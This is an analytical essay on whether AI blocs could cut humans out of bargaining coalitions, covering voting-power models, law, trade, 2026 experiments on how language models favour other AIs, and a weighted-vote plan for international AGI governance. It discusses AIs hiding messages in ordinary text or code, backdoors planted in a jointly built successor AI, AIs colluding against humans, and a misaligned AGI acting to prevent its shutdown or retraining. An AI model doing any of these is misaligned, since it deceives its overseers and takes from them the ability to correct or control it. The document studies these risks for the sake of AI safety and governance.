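Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could make agreements that humans could not join. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that both are honest. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could watch the third AI being built, but would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or recognise one that would cheat them.

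According to Ruthenis, the third AI's values would be a weighted sum of its makers' values, and its makers would hand over all their resources to it. In voting terms, blocs with 45 and 40 votes would merge into one with 85, which is a dictator. Humans would go from having as much power as either bloc to being a dummy player.

One of the AIs could help humans join the agreement by teaching them how to specify and check an AI's values. Ruthenis sees no reason why it would, since it would then have to share with another party. Humans could not safely force the information out of an AI either, because they could not tell a real solution from a fake one.

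Ruthenis thinks inspection and joint successors are plausible but unnecessary for the argument. He thinks the powerful often manage to exploit the weak, despite hating each other, because they communicate with each other more easily. If rivals can exchange a hundred offers in the time a human needs to make one, they have more chances to adjust a deal in their favour.

Suppose humans and two AI blocs bargain over a prize, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model. Any two of the three parties can pass a proposal, each failed round shrinks the prize by a fifth, and the two AI blocs are equally likely to propose. The table shows what share humans can expect, depending on how often they propose.

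| How often humans propose | Expected human share |
|---|---|
| 1 round in 3 | 33% |
| 1 round in 7 | 33% |
| 1 round in 10 | 25% |
| 1 round in 20 | 14% |
| 1 round in 100 | 3% |
| Never | 0 |

Humans have the same voting power in every row. But if they seldom propose, refusing an offer usually leads to another low offer, with a smaller prize to divide, so they will settle for a very small share.

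When humans propose in fewer than one round in seven, each AI bloc always chooses them as its partner, because they will accept the smallest share of the prize. AI blocs could therefore need human votes constantly and give humans almost nothing in return. This result depends on the prize shrinking with delay. If it never shrinks, humans can expect a third even if they seldom propose. The bargaining experiments with weak players also suggest that real people refuse offers they find insulting, so the lowest predicted shares for humans are probably too low.

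### Rival colonial powers

Ruthenis illustrates the argument with a story about a tribe whose land is wanted by two industrial nations that are old enemies. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation local knowledge and help against the other in return for protection. But the nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Each soon guesses what the other has heard and uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip in larger negotiations. The second nation eventually outbids the tribe, and the two nations divide the land.

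A commenter on the essay disagrees with this account of colonial history, replying that colonial powers raced and fought each other, cooperated very little, and that many tribes took sides. The choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asks how often colonised peoples ended up better off, and the commenter agrees that they generally did not.

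The Cherokee are a less encouraging example than the commenter implies, because a party that is valuable when two rivals are evenly matched loses that value when one of them wins. As Assadi recounts, the Cherokee had treaties with the federal government and had taken up modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. By then Britain, France and Spain no longer competed with the United States in the region, so the Cherokee had no other power to turn to.

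Assadi also points out that conquerors often took far less than everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948. His clearest case of total and profitable expropriation is Tasmania, where a people isolated for about 12,000 years suddenly met a far stronger society. He concludes that humans are in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs appears abruptly, and in less danger if AIs develop gradually inside organisations that also include humans.

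### Whether AIs could trust one another

Most of the exclusion argument depends on AIs being able to verify each other's intentions. Assadi doubts that sharing code would be enough. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and reading the enormous tables of numbers that make them up does not reveal what they will do. If AIs jointly built a successor, one party could hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might be unable to inspect the design. Yudkowsky and Soares see this inspection problem for humans, but a weaker AI would also face it when dealing with a stronger one.

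Assadi draws on bargaining theory, which gives two main reasons why even fully rational parties fail to agree. They may have private information that they cannot reveal without losing an advantage, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Greater intelligence does not remove either problem. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly.

Ownership adds another barrier, because a company that spends a fortune training a model has good reason to keep its parameters secret from competitors and their AIs. The company also has good reason to examine its own model with the best tools available. Any method that let one AI verify another's intentions would be useful for this, so a breakthrough that helped AIs trust each other might also help people catch them conspiring. This argument is persuasive while humans control the hardware and can understand the results,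 but it is much weaker if only an AI can interpret them, since humans would then have to trust that AI.

Ruthenis also argues that AIs might not need to communicate openly, because they could hide messages in ordinary text or code. Very good reasoners might even coordinate without communicating, if they thought so similarly that each could predict the others' choices. Another commenter objects that engineers can run AI systems without letting them remember past requests or know who sent the current one. Such a system might check a patient's treatment plan and then check whether a building is safe, with no memory of the first task. That would make plotting much harder. But a system used this way is hardly a party in the voting sense, because a party needs aims that last from one decision to the next. The precaution could prevent AI blocs from forming, but it would not help humans bargain with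 blocs that already existed.

### AIs that partly share human aims

The commenter who disputes the colonial history also thinks that Ruthenis is attacking a straw man. In the commenter's view, the better argument is that some AIs will probably be partly aligned with humans, and the human interests they share would give them a natural basis for a coalition. The misaligned AIs would then have to form a counter-coalition, even though their aims are random and they have little in common. The commenter compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

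Such a coalition could protect humans without giving them any power. In [51; 30, 30, 39, 1], suppose the two blocs with 30 votes are partly aligned. Together they can pass anything, and humans are a dummy. Humans get what they want when both blocs want it too, which Brian Barry would have called luck, but they have no say when the blocs' aims differ from theirs. If the partly aligned blocs have 25 votes each and the misaligned bloc has 49, the coalition needs the human vote to reach 51. This gives humans real influence, but only because the two sides are almost equal.

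The Soviet Union weakens the wartime comparison. It was essential to the Allied victory, but it was not a democracy that shared its partners' regard for their citizens, and it joined because Germany attacked it. The commenter acknowledges that the Soviets had earlier sided with the Axis and were in conflict with the West as soon as the war ended. Shared values may help a coalition form, but they did not determine which side won.

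### Law as a substitute for power

Humans might not need to be anyone's partner if AIs had reasons of their own to obey laws that also protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this in *Prefer law to values* (2009). He compares planning for a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, people could live comfortably on their savings. Hanson therefore thinks creating good shared law matters more than giving robots the right values.

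*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains the mechanism that Hanson's post leaves out. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law works because a very large group commits in advance to defend anyone who is being dominated. Some members can be powerless, as long as most of the power stays on the side of the law.

Two things discourage the powerful from changing sides. Anyone who tries to organise a majority against a minority risks being reported and punished before the majority is ready. A successful attack also sets a precedent, so the members of the new majority would have to wonder which of them might be attacked next.

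Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth apart from federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks sympathy for Alaskans is part of why they don't, but that the main reason is the economic disaster that would follow if nobody's property were safe. If Assadi is right, AIs would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if human labour had become worthless.

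Law would be valuable to a dummy player because it gives the strong, who fear they could be next, a reason to protect a party they don't need. But that fear is not always rational. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, three countries that can restrain one another can eliminate a small fourth country and then live in peace. AI blocs in a similar balance could take human property and still be safe from each other.

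Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty, which is that an AI could rob humans without leading other AIs to expect the same treatment, just as someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn does not conclude that he is a thief. Historically, laws have often protected some groups and not others. Slaveholders in the American South, for example, had secure property rights for generations, and slavery did not make them expect to be enslaved.

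*Might law save us from uncaring AI* anticipates this objection. It warns that the precedent loses its force if there is an obvious line between the victims and everyone else, because people can treat the attack as a special case. It therefore suggests avoiding separate laws for humans and robots, and welcomes a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, which would blur the line. The disagreement about law is probably mainly about how obvious that line would be. Assadi thinks mixed coalitions of humans and AIs are at least as natural as a split between the two, and that denying AIs rights would itself create the dangerous line. But the difference between a human and an AI is at least as easy to see as most differences people have used to exclude each other.

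### Trade with parties that nobody needs to win

A party whose votes no coalition needs may still have something to trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that under current law, an AI company would want to shut down or retrain a misaligned AGI, and the AGI would want to prevent this. Each side does best by striking first, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to fight would be unenforceable, since after a war there might be nobody left to sue. But contracts would make many small trades possible, and the value of future trades would give both sides a reason not to fight.

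Humans would probably have something to offer even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has a limited supply of chips. Any computing time it uses to control maintenance robots reduces the time left for finding primes. It could therefore gain by paying humans to maintain its servers, even though it could do the work better itself.

Whether AI blocs would need humans as partners depends on what the AIs are short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI constrained mainly by energy would do better to take the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and also warn that easy coordination among many copies of an AI could remove the incentives for peace. Their argument therefore assumes, but does not show, that AIs won't coordinate extremely well.

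War also destroys resources, so the two sides can both gain by settling. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

The same calculation works for a much weaker party. If humans had a 1% chance of winning, war would be worth 0.8% to them and 79.2% to the AIs. Both sides would prefer any settlement that gave humans between 0.8% and 20.8% to war. If war destroyed only 1% of resources, the range would shrink to about 1% to 2%.

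The weak gain bargaining power from the losses a war would inflict on the strong, and those losses are likely to shrink as the gap in power grows. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore limits its analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power, since strategic models do not apply to people stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep the losses high, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. That threat would give humans bargaining power even if no AI bloc needed their votes to form a winning coalition.

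Even a settlement that benefits both sides can fail. Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win a conflict, because AI abilities are hard to measure. An AI whose power is growing also cannot credibly promise to accept the same terms later. And the two sides may lack obvious limits to agree on. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities, but AIs may not have any.

### How language models treat partners

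Several experiments published in 2026 test how and with whom current language models cooperate. The results do not suggest that AI agents automatically unite against humans.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two groups with no meaningful difference between them. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. When one recipient was from the agent's own group and the other from the rival group, agents favoured their own group in all three sets of payoffs.

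In a second version, the experimenters told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose divisions near the middle. The favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with a human.

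This mildly supports the argument that AI blocs would be rivals, since an arbitrary label was enough to set AI agents against each other. But the agents were dividing points between other recipients and gave up nothing by being fair to humans. An AI bloc choosing a coalition partner would have more at stake.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how often 12 language models go along with a majority, even when it is wrong, and finds a slight preference for other AIs. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when they had no information about who was in the majority, and 17.4% when the majority were fellow AIs and the experiment contrasted AIs with humans. But an arbitrary group label raised conformity to 16.4%, so the distinction between AIs and humans added only about one percentage point to the effect of belonging to any group. A majority from the same family of models also produced 16.4%,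 though that increase was not statistically significant. For comparison, the study cites a 1990 experiment on people, in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the subject's own group.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game in which each player has a secret objective and can privately negotiate non-binding deals with the others. Humans were significantly less reliable partners than AI agents and preferred simpler deals. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counter-offer, compared with 67.6% for the agents. An agent that noticed these differences would have another reason to prefer other agents as allies.

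However, these habits are easy to change. When O'Neill and colleagues gave the agents new instructions based on what they had learned, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. A bloc's behaviour in a coalition may therefore depend as much on its owner's instructions as on the model.

Models also differ widely in how much they cooperate with copies of themselves. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute, with no communication or manager.

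| Model | How often it cooperated | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0 |

Qwen contributed nothing even to other copies of Qwen, so copies of the same model will not necessarily act as one bloc. Qwen also made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them, far more than any other model. But some of these models, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared, and a newer model could behave differently. None of these experiments tests the situation that matters most here, in which humans have a small voting share and AI blocs have a real reason to bypass it.

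### A proposed body with weighted votes

AIs might one day literally vote. Goldstein imagines them organising strikes, pooling money in digital currencies and making collective decisions by formal voting rules. He also suggests that humans could reduce the risk of war by making AIs citizens of existing countries or by founding a democratic AI state. If each AI had one vote, power would depend on who could make the most copies. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because AIs are so easy to copy. They make no firm recommendation about whether AIs should have the vote, and note that the United States enforces the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizens, who cannot vote in federal elections.

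A more detailed plan gives the votes to states that would jointly own the most powerful AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* had left voting shares to future work, and the newer plan supplies them:

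- The United States holds 52% of the equity.
- Eight other founders together hold 15%. They are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.
- Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves share 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23%, but only countries get votes.

Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. The United States holds more than half the equity, so it is a dictator on those decisions and every other country is a dummy. According to the plan, the United States is given the power to decide most matters because it would not join otherwise.

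Major decisions, including what aims to give the AI, whether to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), have a stricter rule. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States can veto these decisions because everyone else together has at most 48% of the equity, but it needs at least five other founders to pass one.

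Countries outside the founding group might still be dummies. Equity bought by companies carries no votes, so the American share of the votes could be higher than 52%. The founders hold 67 points of equity. If other countries hold 11 points or fewer, the United States alone has at least two-thirds of the votes (52 of 78). Only the number of founders then matters, and no other country's vote can change the result. The reserved 10% would leave these countries as dummies unless together they also bought more than one point of the equity on sale.

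The table gives Penrose-Banzhaf measures for three cases, assuming that the eight smaller founders have equal shares. In the last row, countries own all the remaining equity and vote as one bloc, which is the most favourable case for them, though unlikely.

| Decision | United States | Each other founder | Countries outside the founding group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Major, other countries with 11 points or fewer | 36% | 14% | 0 |
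| Major, other countries with 33 points as one bloc | 18% | 7% | 18% |

The plan could avoid this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. But without support from the remaining equity, a major decision would need the United States and all eight other founders, who together have exactly 67%, so each founder would have a veto.

Forethought's proposal would also give the smaller founders a power that these calculations leave out. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States, in case the United States tried to take control of the project after building AGI. New Zealand might hold about 2% of the equity and be a dummy in every ordinary vote, but if its switch worked, the United States would have to consider how New Zealand might react.
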